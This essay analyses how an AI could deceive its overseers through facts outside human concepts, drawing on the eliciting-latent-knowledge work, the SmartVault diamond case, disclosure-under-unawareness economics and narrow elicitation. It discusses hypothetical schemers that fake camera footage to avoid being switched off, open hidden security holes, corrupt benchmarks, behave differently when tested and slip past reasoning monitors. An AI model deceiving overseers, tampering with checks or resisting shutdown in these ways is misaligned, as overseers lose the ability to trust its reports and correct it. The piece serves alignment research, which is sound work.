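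The last case is the human simulator, the reporter that gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. It reports that the diamond is there when it isn't, and the owner believes the report. But the system need not contain anything that aims to give her that belief. Mahon gives a similar example, in which Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects the talk to be about C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan would say she deceived him, while many other philosophers would say she only misled him, a word they use whether or not the effect is intended. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) follows the narrower usage of "deceive" for AI, on which one can accidentally give someone a false belief without deceiving them.

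| Case | What the owner falsely believes | If the AI intends her to believe it | If nothing intends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera defeated by unknown physics | The diamond is there | Deception | Misleading |
| True but selective report | Nothing unusual is happening | Deception | Misleading |
| Fact with no bearing on her views | Nothing | Ignorance | Ignorance |
| Human simulator | The diamond is there | Does not arise | Misleading |

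Honesty is separate from deception. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the human simulator gives a dishonest answer when it says "Yes" although the predictor represents the theft, regardless of intent. The selective report may contain only honest answers, though, because the definition applies to answers to questions about a named variable, and nobody has named z.

Some researchers prefer a definition wide enough to include the human simulator. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its causal effects, so that researchers can detect it without settling whether a system has mental states. Park and colleagues define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring the AI to have beliefs or goals of its own. A definition this wide is reasonable for counting harms, since the owner loses her diamond either way, but it is less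 useful for working out why the system gave the false answer and what would make it stop.

### A search for good footage and a scheming model

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a language model might state the same falsehood. The model may be repeating a common misconception because its training made that continuation likely, or it may have chosen the falsehood because it expects the statement to mislead. Similarly, an AI in the vault case can end up relying on z in two ways.

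The search described earlier ranks plans using a model of how people would mark the forecast footage. The owner's approval doesn't change those predicted marks, so the search would choose the false picture even if she were certain to approve whatever the vault did. By the intention test, then, it isn't trying to influence her decision. A scheming model might instead fake the picture so that she won't switch it off and it can stay in control of the vault. That model would have no further use for the fake if she were certain never to switch it off, so by the same test it is trying to influence her decision.

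Some systems fall in between. A reporter that has learned through reward to seek the owner's approval would have no reason to avoid an honest answer if approval were guaranteed. By the same test, it intends to win her approval, and it deceives her when it does so with a falsehood it doesn't believe. A human simulator that only computes what a person would conclude would give the same answer even if approval were guaranteed. The two could give matching answers for years, and one would have to change their circumstances to tell them apart. I think the test attributes intention a little too readily here, since few people would say the first reporter had a plan.

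The search can end up favouring tampering plans that rely on a fact outside human concepts, even if nothing in it represents which concepts people have and nobody is looking for such a fact. Suppose ten candidate plans tamper with the camera, and people would recognise the trick in nine of them and mark those down. The only tampering plan left is the tenth, which relies on z.

A schemer also needs a goal of its own and some idea of what its overseers can't understand. It can then choose when to use z, avoid using it when it thinks people are testing it, and withhold an explanation that would have taught them the concept. Better marking might repair the search, but a schemer could adapt to the new marking. The intention to deceive can also come from people. If a manufacturer knows about z and sells the vault without mentioning it, the manufacturer is the one deceiving the owner.

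### Silence about something the listener cannot conceive

When someone with an interest in the outcome knows more than you do, one defence is to treat silence as bad news. In the classic economic result, due to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, a seller knows the quality of a good and can prove it. The seller may be vague but can't lie. Sellers of poor goods can't hide the poor quality by keeping quiet, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

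Suppose quality is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and the buyer does best to buy 10, 20 or 30 units respectively. If she is unsure of the quality, she buys the average of the quantities that might be best. The seller just wants to sell as many units as possible.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would purchase 20 units. A seller with high-quality goods would rather prove their quality and sell 30. Silence then means that quality is low or medium, so she buys 15 from a silent seller. A seller with medium-quality goods now does better to prove their quality and sell 20. Only sellers with low-quality goods are left, so she buys 10 from anyone who stays silent. The buyer ends up knowing the quality in every case. Economists call this process unravelling.

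Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, reach the same result by repeating this kind of reasoning, with a cautious buyer who never rules out anything the seller might still reasonably do. They then show that the result can fail if quality has a dimension the buyer has no concept of.

To see how, suppose that some goods also have a flaw that lowers the best quantity by 5.

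| Quality | Best quantity without the flaw | Best quantity with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 |
| High | 30 | 25 |

A buyer who knows that such flaws exist can reason as before. Sellers of flawless goods will prove that their goods are flawless, so she takes silence about the flaw to mean that the good has it. But if she has no concept of the flaw, she values every good as though it were flawless. A seller with a high-quality, flawed good proves that the quality is high, doesn't mention the flaw, and sells 30 units instead of 25. The buyer isn't careless, and she still reasons correctly about quality, but she can't learn anything from the seller's silence about the flaw because she doesn't notice that he has left anything out. A seller whose good doesn't have the flaw has no reason to mention it either, since he already sells the full quantity.

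In Heifetz and colleagues' example, a feature the buyer is unaware of makes a good product better and a poor one worse. Sellers of good products with the feature therefore tell her about it, while sellers of poor products with the feature leave her unaware. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs a supplier might have. If she has overlooked only costs lower than those she has in mind, no supplier tells her about them.

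*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) tested this with people. Pairs of participants played 15 rounds in which a seller could reveal whether a good had quality 2 or 3. In round 16, the goods also had a feature, a or b. In some sessions both players learned of the feature, and in others only the seller did. When a good had quality 2 and feature a, the buyer's best choice was to buy one unit, which gave a payoff of 14. A buyer who didn't know about the feature would want two units, expecting a payoff of 16 but getting 8, and the seller's revenue would rise from $4 to $8.

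Unravelling was less frequent when buyers were unaware, as the theory predicts, but in the 2017 draft the difference was only marginally significant. In a later version, Li and Schipper (2025) again find results consistent with the prediction, but attribute them to some sellers naively mentioning the second dimension, which confused the buyers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people exploit such silence in practice, though the logic of the model doesn't depend on it.

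One person's unawareness can also harm others. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a monopolist with both aware and unaware customers, and find that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of unaware customers grows. A firm that can target its messages precisely discloses more, because it can inform the aware customers without alerting the unaware ones. They suggest that a regulator may want to make disclosure mandatory, but to do that the regulator must know what to ask for.

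Like the AI that wrote the selective report, the seller of the flawed good has said only true things, and the buyer wrongly believes, as he intends, that 30 units is the right amount. If the flaw made no difference to how much she should buy, he would gain nothing by hiding it. A knowing deceiver will therefore usually have a reason to hide facts of the second case and little reason to hide those of the third.

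The models understate the overseers' difficulty by assuming that the informed party can't lie. But they also overstate it, because the unaware buyer has no idea that she is missing anything, whereas overseers who have thought about ontology mismatch know that an AI may have concepts they lack. Such overseers could be suspicious in general, without knowing what specifically to suspect.

Suppose the buyer suspects that a third of high-quality goods have some flaw she can't conceive of, and guesses correctly that it would lower the best quantity by 5. She then buys the average of 30, 30 and 25, about 28.3 units. This limits her losses, but she buys the same amount whether or not the good is flawed. If a seller can explain the flaw to her and prove that his good doesn't have it, he sells 30, and unravelling starts again because she now knows which fact a silent seller isn't disclosing. If nobody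 can explain the flaw before she has to buy, she can't understand a proof that it is absent, so honest and dishonest sellers both lose sales.

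## The argument that human checks would miss it

General suspicion of an AI has drawbacks for overseers even when the AI is honest, so they need to know how strong the grounds for it are. The argument that an AI could mislead them through facts outside human concepts has five premises.

1. The AI's world model contains variables that match no available human concept.
2. Some plans work through those variables and look good to every check people can make.
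3. Selection for human approval favours such plans, or a scheming AI chooses one.
4. A reporter that learns from human judgement doesn't flag them.
5. The results are bad by human standards.

If all five premises are true, people will approve plans whose results they would reject if they understood them, and neither their checks nor the AI's reports will reveal the problem. The premises must also be true of the same plan. An AI might use a variable like z to forecast the weather but fool the camera with an ordinary screen. It would have a concept people lack and would be deceiving them, but the deception wouldn't depend on the concept.

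Whether AI models have such variables is a question for measurement. One can test the rest of the argument by supposing that they do.

### From a variable to a plan

An AI that has a concept of z may still have no way to use it, just as astronomers understand eclipses but can't cause one. To use z to deceive people, the AI must be able to change z or take advantage of it, and z must affect something people rely on, such as the camera's picture.

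*My research methodology*, a post by Christiano, describes an AI that chooses plans the same way as the SmartVault, in a story where both conditions hold. The AI's predictive model captures more about the world than the people who mark its forecasts understand. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model represents clearly but that are "completely incomprehensible and invisible to humans", and then use that influence to show the cameras a false scene. That scene can look better than any future the AI could actually bring about, so the search picks a plan that produces it.

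Christiano suggests that an AI designing a computing cluster might set some configuration files so that they open security holes nobody understands, and send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The AI could then corrupt the benchmarks people use to estimate the cluster's performance. He thinks something like this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though it is far from certain and might take a long time.

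People already know what security holes, emails and false benchmarks are, though, and in this example they lack only an understanding of how the settings open the holes. So the example makes it plausible that a plan could pass people's checks, but it gives less support to the idea that the plan would need a concept they don't have.

Passing every check is also hard. People can send an inspector, try part of the plan on a small scale, or have a second AI look for faults, and each independent check adds another way for the plan to fail. A plan that works through z has an advantage because people design checks for things they can think of, so none of the checks is for z. An instrument might still react to z with a reading nobody can explain, and people would then at least know that something odd was going on.

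In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives reasons to expect checking to get harder. AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and they think quickly and are very numerous. People who deploy an AI in a field now often have to understand that field quite well, but AI may take over deployment too. People would then know less about what they were checking, even if nobody intended this.

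The premise about selection depends partly on how many plans the search looks at. Suppose that one candidate in a million defeats every check by way of z, and that it scores higher than any honest plan, because every honest defence has some chance of failing. A search through N random candidates finds at least one such plan with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

This comes to 0.1% for a thousand candidates, 63% for a million, and over 99.9% for ten million. One such plan is enough, since the search carries out whichever plan scores highest. A very rare kind of plan can therefore become the usual outcome just because the designers give the search more computing power. Nobody knows the true proportion of such plans, and for many tasks it may be zero. If an honest plan already gets full marks, as it might for a diamond nobody is trying to steal, tampering cannot score higher.

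A schemer doesn't depend on luck in this way, because it can look for such a plan on purpose.

### Better labels, and the reporters that still pass

Christiano and colleagues put most of their effort into the premise about reports, which they test with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method and describes the reporter it ought to produce. The breaker describes a possible situation, including how the predictor works inside, in which the method produces a bad reporter. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the situation contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder can show neither, the method fails, however unlikely the situation is, and the builder has to propose another.

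The human simulator is already a counterexample to training on easy questions, because every label recorded what somebody concluded from the footage and the actions. The builder's next proposals try to get labels from people who know more than the footage and actions reveal.

In the first, a trusted person operates the vault herself, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. The operator's label records that she tampered with it. An observer who checked three flaws at random would include the right one only 3% of the time, so a reporter that imitates the observer would now get most of these cases wrong.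 A direct translator would get them right whenever the predictor had detected the trick.

The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons in human concepts but does it much better. It checks for all hundred flaws, finds number 9, and gives the same answer as the operator. It makes mistakes only where the predictor has missed the trick, and the direct translator makes mistakes there too. If the predictor correctly forecasts clean footage from a hacked camera, it must have identified the flaw, and a reporter with equally good reasoning can identify it as well. So the operator's labels don't distinguish the two reporters.

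In reality, nobody could go through everything an operator might think of. If she encrypts a message, an equally clever observer would need an impossibly long time to decipher it. But the direct translator could fail on such a case too, and then the case wouldn't help training select it over the human simulator.

The improved reporter still misses the transistor attack described earlier. That attack relies on physics no human has discovered, so the operator can't put it into the training data on purpose. She might stumble on it by chance, but she would be as surprised by the result as the observer, and her label would be no better.

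The builder next proposes teaching people the missing physics. AI assistants could speed up science and explain what they find, so that human concepts keep pace with the AI's. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are among the existing proposals for building assistants that people could trust to do this. Roughly, they train AIs only on tasks that can be split into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the smallest parts directly. These methods may fail for other reasons, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they work and that the assistants honestly describe what they learn. With this help, an operator could devise attacks that rely on the new physics, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts would mislabel them.

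The breaker answers this time that explaining what a predictor knows may take far more computation than training it, as the comparison with protein folding suggested. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the AI. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train, the designers can use another 10, and learning to explain everything the predictor knows would take 1,000. People will then understand only what 10 units of assisted science can teach them. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with that much understanding agrees with every label, but it misses any attack that takes more understanding to detect.

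*My research methodology* gives a reason why the gap might be large. To find a good model of physics, training may try an enormous number of candidates. The finished AI couldn't repeat that work when someone questions it, and it couldn't have memorised all the intermediate results. An assistant therefore couldn't split the discovery into pieces for people to check. People who refuse to use a model they can't check fall behind competitors who do use it, but people who use it can't tell whether a plan relies on something off-screen, such as the code running on a computer that handles the camera's picture.

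This counterexample depends on a limit on resources, and has much less force against overseers who can use ten times as much or who can wait. A builder could also try to prove that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues say this would be a legitimate way to win the round, but they don't see how to do it. Nobody in the exchange has shown that science and gradient descent need different amounts of resources, either.

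If gradient descent is much better at finding concepts, people might use it to improve their own, which is the idea behind imitative generalization. This method learns how well people with AI assistants would predict the data after adopting different changes to the human world model. It searches for the change that lets them predict best, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. The hope is that the search will add the physics of transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. An operator with the improved model could then label even attacks that nobody could have found by ordinary science.

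The breaker answers that the best model for predicting footage may not contain "diamond" or "robber". Suppose the search scores each change by how well it fits the data minus a penalty for improbability. One change describes the world in terms of tiny particles and scores −100 for fit with a penalty of 40, for a total of −140. If the model can already predict every pixel, adding a definition of "diamond" in terms of those particles leaves the fit at −100. But the definition is one more claim that might be wrong, so the penalty rises to 50 and the total falls to −150. The search leaves the definition out. People who adopt the winning model can predict the footage better than before, but they can't label anything except the footage. The model might instead keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

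Christiano first told this story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, but then found a contradiction in it. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He concluded that the AI must reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but that its model could still be lower-level than ours, or simpler than ours and alien. He thinks this revised story is probably possible. The builder can therefore challenge a story by finding a contradiction in it, although this contradiction did not rule out the revised version.

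People could also study the winning model itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that turns it into a video of ourselves walking around. Working out that code through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once people had it, they might match its parts to everyday things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious when they saw it. But to train a reporter this way, someone must specify what makes a match correct for any model the search might produce. Otherwise, the match people settle on could be another human simulator.

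All of these proposals have the same difficulty. People can label only what they can understand with the help they have, and a reporter that reasons perfectly up to that limit will match every label. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, better data alone can't solve the problem, and training must also favour honest reporters in some other way.

Each of the bad reporters gives a false answer. If training produced the direct translator instead, it would report the transistor attack. The premise about reports would then be true only of plans under which everything people ask has a reassuring and correct answer, as when the AI chooses state 2 of the vault over state 1.

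### Whether the results would be bad

A plan that works through z and passes every check can still leave the diamond on its pedestal, so the argument so far doesn't show that the results will be bad. Selecting plans for approval ignores anything that doesn't affect their scores, though it doesn't aim at harm. Once a plan controls the picture, guarding the diamond adds nothing to the plan's score. If guarding takes effort that could go into the picture, the highest-scoring plans will tend to neglect it. In Christiano's story, the AI also covertly gathers resources to keep up the fiction, and people may want those resources for other things.

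A schemer's plan is bad for people to the extent that its goals conflict with theirs. The harm may be ordinary, like a missing diamond. One reply to the whole argument is that people could always describe serious harm in ordinary terms. To learn of such harm, they would need an honest reporter but no new concepts.

### What a worst-case counterexample proves

The breaker wins a round by describing a way the proposal could fail, even if that failure is unlikely. A long run of defeated proposals therefore doesn't mean that AI systems will probably deceive anyone in this way.

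Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works for AI at about the human level may stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another, and that clear warnings may not come until the danger is close. They therefore want a method that works however the model turns out. Looking for such a method may even be easier in some respects, because researchers can test ideas on greatly simplified cases with pen and paper instead of waiting for experiments. *My research methodology* puts the chance of finding a method that survives every plausible failure story at 25–50%. It also gives perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work matters.

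Critics object that real neural networks don't look like the models in these stories, which simulate physics or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but replies that powerful networks will probably take some similar steps, and that he knows of no alignment proposal that works because a network is complicated. A method that fails on a simple model is therefore unlikely to work on a messy one. This is a good reason not to certify a method with a known counterexample, but a much weaker reason to predict that the counterexample will occur in practice, since a messy network might be honest for reasons unrelated to the method.

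Christiano and colleagues are very unsure how much concepts in particular matter. They tentatively divide the difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge into ontology identification and learned optimisation, where the predictor itself contains processes that learn or pursue goals. They say ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. These figures are shares of a research problem, and Christiano and colleagues don't estimate the probability that an AI will mislead people through facts they can't conceive.

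*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a fictional account of how AI could go wrong, comes with a similar caution that it isn't meant as the most likely future. Its author says that alignment is harder, society copes better and the outcome is worse in the story than he expects, and he places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

If the argument's premises could all be true together, overseers can't rule out this kind of deception with the training methods described so far. The stronger conclusion, that they should expect it, requires each premise to be likely given the ones before it, and only the premise about reports has had this much scrutiny.

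### Why an AI would not just tell an ordinary lie

Putting a screen in front of the camera requires no new physics, so a search process or a scheming model should find that trick long before one that relies on facts humans have no concepts for. The usual reply is that people will catch the ordinary tricks and train them away, leaving the exotic ones. The strength of this reply depends on how many of the ordinary tricks people catch.

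Suppose a search considers a thousand ordinary tricks for every exotic one that works through z, and that people never catch the exotic ones.

| Share of ordinary tricks people catch | Ordinary tricks left for each exotic one |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 |

People have to catch 99.9% of ordinary tricks before exotic ones are as common as the ordinary ones that remain. Overseers who catch 90% should expect most of the tricks they miss to be ordinary, like flaw number 9, which anyone could understand but nobody happened to check for. So the objection is right about overseers whose checks are mediocre, and it gets weaker as the checks improve. Better checks still help, because they cut the total number of tricks that get through from 1,001 to 1.1. But honesty would have little advantage in a search large enough to find the exotic trick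 anyway.

The ratio of a thousand to one is an assumption, and it would change with the task. When a diamond is guarded with a single camera, there are many ordinary ways to cheat. If people have blocked nearly all of the ordinary ways, as they might with a very secure computer, most of the remaining attacks could rely on unknown physics.

Training is also different from filtering out bad plans. When people penalise every trick they catch, an AI might learn not to tamper at all, or only to avoid tampering that people catch. Both would get the same marks, as the two reporters did. If the AI learned not to tamper at all, the argument would fail, and the counterexamples don't rule that out.

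*thoughts on solving deep deception* gives a reason not to count on it. A person can mislead someone without ever thinking about how to deceive them. Similarly, if deceiving people is very useful to an AI and its designers only forbid it to think explicitly about doing so, they may eventually get an AI that deceives them without such thoughts. This too is an argument about what could happen, without an experiment to support it. It applies most directly to defences that monitor an AI's reasoning for signs of deceit. Even if the AI had thought explicitly about z, a plan that works through z could look innocent to such a monitor, because the monitor's designers wouldn't recognise z either.

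### What the AI would have to be able to do

A search needs only three things to end up relying on z. Its predictor must represent z well enough to forecast what the camera will show after a plan that uses z. The vault's actuators must be able to carry out that plan, and the search must be wide enough to find it.

Even this demands a lot of the predictor, which has to be right about situations that nobody has deliberately created. Otherwise, its forecast of a perfect picture will be wrong and the plan will visibly fail. Christiano and colleagues mention that designers may have to train the predictor in stages, on increasingly sophisticated plans, before it can forecast the consequences of very sophisticated ones. If so, early uses of z may appear in the training data while they still sometimes fail, and people would have a chance to notice them. They would have less chance if the predictor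 generalised well from ordinary data.

A schemer needs all of this, as well as a goal of its own and some knowledge of its overseers' limits. It must also keep its reports consistent with the false picture. Rehearsing is risky because a failed attempt could show people that a new kind of attack exists. The schemer would have to be good at predicting both people and physics, and a system might well be far ahead of humans at only one of these.

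A search would move gradually from crude tricks to exotic ones. The selection process and the scoring would stay the same, and only the surviving plans would change. They might at first rely on a flaw the observer forgot to check, later on one that no person has found yet, and eventually on physics that people have no concepts for. Overseers would probably see plenty of crude tricks before any exotic ones, which would be a useful warning. But if they later caught fewer tricks, that could mean either that the AI had become more honest or that its tricks had become harder to catch.

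A schemer's skill could also grow gradually, because the schemer needs a model of what its overseer knows both to guess that she hasn't thought of something and to judge that she couldn't understand it. But if AI quickly becomes superhuman in the areas that matter, as Christiano and colleagues fear, even continuous growth could leave little time to respond.

The larger difference would be in how people could respond after a trick succeeded. If the owner discovers that a screen fooled the camera, she can add a check for screens. If the diamond disappears through z, she may learn that it is gone and that the camera was wrong, but she can't design a check for z. She could still move the diamond, switch the AI off, or add a different kind of sensor and hope that z doesn't affect it.

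## Whether honest answers to ordinary questions would be enough

An owner who can't design a check for z may not need one, because she wants to know whether her diamond is in the vault, and an honest reporter could tell her that without mentioning z. Training an honest reporter is a separate problem. If it can be solved, Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to ordinary questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, even if humans still had no concepts for many facts.

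They call this limited aim narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer honestly only when people already understand the question and the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening. It doesn't have to teach new concepts or decide borderline cases.

They expect this to suffice because securing a good future is a lot like guarding a diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Questions about safety should also have clear answers as long as things go well, because if nobody can say whether people are still alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

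### The story behind the picture

Suppose the cameras show people living normal lives. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they carried on as before, and working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage:

- The data doesn't come from the camera.
- The camera's photodetectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it is pointing at a moving picture of a person.
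- The camera is filming automata that look like people.
- The people are real, but they are actors whom somebody has trained to look happy.
- The original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

The footage looks normal in the ordinary story because people's lives are normal, whereas in all the other stories somebody worked to make it look that way. A moving picture could show almost anything, so making it show people going about their usual business takes effort. Computers that control someone's neurons could likewise make him behave in many ways, and he seems like himself only because whoever runs them is impersonating him.

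The reporter therefore has to be honest about why the footage looks as it does. If someone kidnapped a man last night and left a double in his place, the reporter must not say that the man looks the same as yesterday because people don't change much in a day. It doesn't have to explain how the double was made. Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer that the resemblance is due to chance, where "chance" covers everything that people's own world model treats as noise. They think it might be better to say that something beyond human understanding happened, but they don't consider the difference important. The listener learns from either answer that the ordinary explanation is false.

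### What the reporter may put down to chance

Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter attribute his answer to randomness. Alice never had any other explanation for the number, and the normal chemistry of Bob's neurons would have been as mysterious to her as the machines.

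She then asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time she can explain his answer by saying that Bob learned it and tends to answer honestly. She doesn't know how memory works, but her explanation still refers to whatever mechanism people normally use to recall facts. If somebody has replaced that mechanism in Bob's brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, the reporter doesn't have to describe the machine, but it must not say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

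The same machines could be at work in both cases, and only the listener's expectations differ. Under narrow elicitation, interference with Bob's brain can therefore go unreported as long as it acts through things that people already regard as random. This is a large gap, because much of a person's life depends on such things, including which thoughts happen to occur to her.

In the chair example, the AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, with no variable for an object that lasts. If someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, its reporter should still say yes. In her world model, the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If somebody had swapped it for an identical-looking chair, the two would look alike because somebody chose a good match, so the reporter must not say that nothing has happened to the chair. If somebody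 had instead replaced it piece by piece within the minute, people could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but it would still be false that nothing had happened to it. The reporter need not say how anyone did it, even if the method relied on principles that people don't understand.

Miasma is a harder case because the human concept is itself a mistake. The overseers believe that bad air causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern of illness that people use the word to explain. But if a bioterrorist found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, they would want the AI to deny that it was miasma. The AI doesn't have to explain viruses in either case. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about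 miasma against a training method, because the concept is too poor for clear right answers. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but the overseers still have to act on the answers. If they are told only that there was miasma, they may burn incense instead of isolating the sick.

In the last example, people ask an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter doesn't have to say whether this is one. But people can ask why it looks like a strawberry. If it came from a strawberry plant, the reporter can say so. If some alien process assembled it, the reporter must not say it came from a plant, but may say the atoms came together by chance. People can then ask where the plant came from, and the plant before that, until they reach one that existed before the AI did anything strange and so isn't ambiguous.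 Christiano and colleagues hope people could trace their own opinions back in a similar way, to check that they reached them by normal reflection.

### Two plans that look the same today

Honest answers can protect the owner from z even if she never learns that z exists. Suppose z is true with probability 0.9 under plan A and 0.01 under plan B. If z is true, people come to harm within five years with probability 0.8, and otherwise nobody does. The probability of harm under each plan is then

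Plan A: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Plan B: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

| What the owner asks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault today? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the camera's picture accurate today? | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is it that people come to harm within five years? | 0.72 | 0.008 |

Every question about today has the same answer for plans A and B, as it did for states 1 and 2 of the eight-state model, but the answer about the next five years shows that plan A is ninety times as dangerous as plan B. If the owner asks why, she may not get an answer she can understand, but she can choose plan B without one.

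The question works only if the AI knows what z leads to. A predictor that has learned to forecast footage one day ahead might track z closely without learning what z does to people over five years. If it gave a 2% chance of harm under both plans, an honest reporter would say 2% for both and would not be hiding anything.

The owner also has to ask about a long enough period. If the harm came in the sixth year, the answer to the five-year question would be zero for both plans. She could ask about ten or fifty years, but the forecasts would be less reliable, and she would find it harder to tell from a description whether such a distant future was good.

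Now suppose that z also affects the owner's judgement. If z is true, she will approve of the plan in five years' time whatever has happened. If z is false, nobody comes to harm and she approves of it for that reason. She asks, "Will I approve of this plan in five years?" The probabilities are

Plan A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

Plan B: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1

Her future approval no longer distinguishes the plans, but the question about harm still does, with answers of 0.72 and 0.008. If she can name the harm today, she should ask what will happen to people rather than what she will think of it.

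This advice doesn't help if z harms nobody in any ordinary way and only changes what she comes to want. Under both plans, the probability of harm is then zero and approval is certain. She could ask what her opinions will be in five years, and a bizarre answer would alarm her. But people's opinions change over five years anyway, often for good reasons, and a list of her future opinions wouldn't show whether they came from learning or tampering. If she asked why she would change her mind, the reporter could attribute it to chance, as with Bob's "7".

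### Subtle manipulation and the advertisement

Christiano and colleagues call this problem subtle manipulation and accept that narrow elicitation doesn't detect it. An honest reporter could distinguish a world where everyone is dead but the cameras show happy people from one where people are safe for reasons they don't understand, but it wouldn't distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works in a way people don't understand. The manipulation might be an ordinary conversation that leaves someone with a view he wouldn't really endorse, or a virus that changes his long-term values with hardly any symptoms.

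The obvious solution to manipulation is a more ambitious reporter that can report whether something a person would object to is influencing her decision. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses doubt that the methods it explores could produce one. Its alternative relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody is choosing their actions very carefully, and doesn't try to detect it.

In one example, a man watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who cares only about making paperclips. Five years later, the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can review his thinking and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that served whatever opinions he ended up with would count the advertisement as a success.

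Before he saw that advertisement, though, he could have watched many others, and he had no strong preference among them. In almost all of the resulting futures, he thinks devoting the world to paperclips would be pretty bad. The proposed remedy is to average his later opinions over all the futures that looked equally acceptable to him beforehand.

Suppose he could watch any one of 1,000 advertisements. He would give a world of paperclips 0 out of 100 after watching any of 999 of them, and 100 after watching the other one. The average is 0.1, so an AI guided by the average won't make the paperclips. Nobody has to know that one of the advertisements was manipulative.

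The owner could use the same method against z. If only a few of the plans that look equally good to her make z likely, the opinions that z produces get little weight. But the average has to cover the options the AI considered before it selected for her later approval. A shortlist made after that selection might consist almost entirely of plans like A, and then most of the selves in the average would be manipulated.

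### Delegating to future selves

Averaging people's later opinions is useful only if those opinions are good. People today can't judge the distant future themselves. To decide whether some alien form of life matters morally, for example, they might need concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues propose that people make only short-range judgements and use them to choose who should judge next.

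Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock the owner's door tonight. Each choice leads to a different version of her tomorrow. She asks ordinary questions about both and learns that one will have eaten and the other will have missed a meal. Other things being equal, she delegates to the one who has eaten. The AI then predicts whom that future self would choose as the next day's delegate, and so on through a long chain. The last delegate judges the actions available today, and the AI chooses the action it predicts she will like most. At any stage, a delegate can choose someone other than her own future self, perhaps because she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser.

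This chain of delegates gives people a way to deal with facts they don't yet have concepts for. If it takes three years to learn to recognise z, the owner can't judge z now, but a delegate three years along the chain might be able to. The owner only has to judge whether tomorrow's self will be safe and still in a position to learn.

Christiano and colleagues think that an AI mostly has to keep people safe and acquire resources and influence that people can use once they know what they want, so they don't expect it to predict in any detail what the last delegate will think. An AI with harmful long-term goals would have to do similar planning on behalf of its own future copies, so they hope that an equally capable AI can do it on behalf of people. They also assume that keeping people safe and reasonably happy in the meantime is fairly easy, and that people won't mind if AI systems mostly wait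 for them to make up their minds.

Keeping people's options open protects them less well against some effects of z. Suppose plan A makes z permanently true, and in thirty years a delegate who understands z would be horrified. In principle, her judgment counts against plan A today. But an AI that can't predict what she will think of z, and knows only that it should protect people and gather resources, would have no reason to avoid plan A. It could answer every question about safety and resources honestly while carrying out a plan that makes z permanent.

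Small mistakes can also add up. If each handover has a 99.9% chance of going well and nobody can repair a bad one, the chance that 1,000 in a row go well is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already live with it. With or without AI, the choices someone makes today affect what sort of person will make her choices tomorrow. That is a fair reply about accidental errors, but ordinary life doesn't usually involve a powerful search through a person's possible futures, and such a search might find the one handover where her judgement is weakest. Christiano and colleagues do mention that delegating to a range of possible people may be safer than delegating to a single one, in case the person picked is unusually likely to choose badly.

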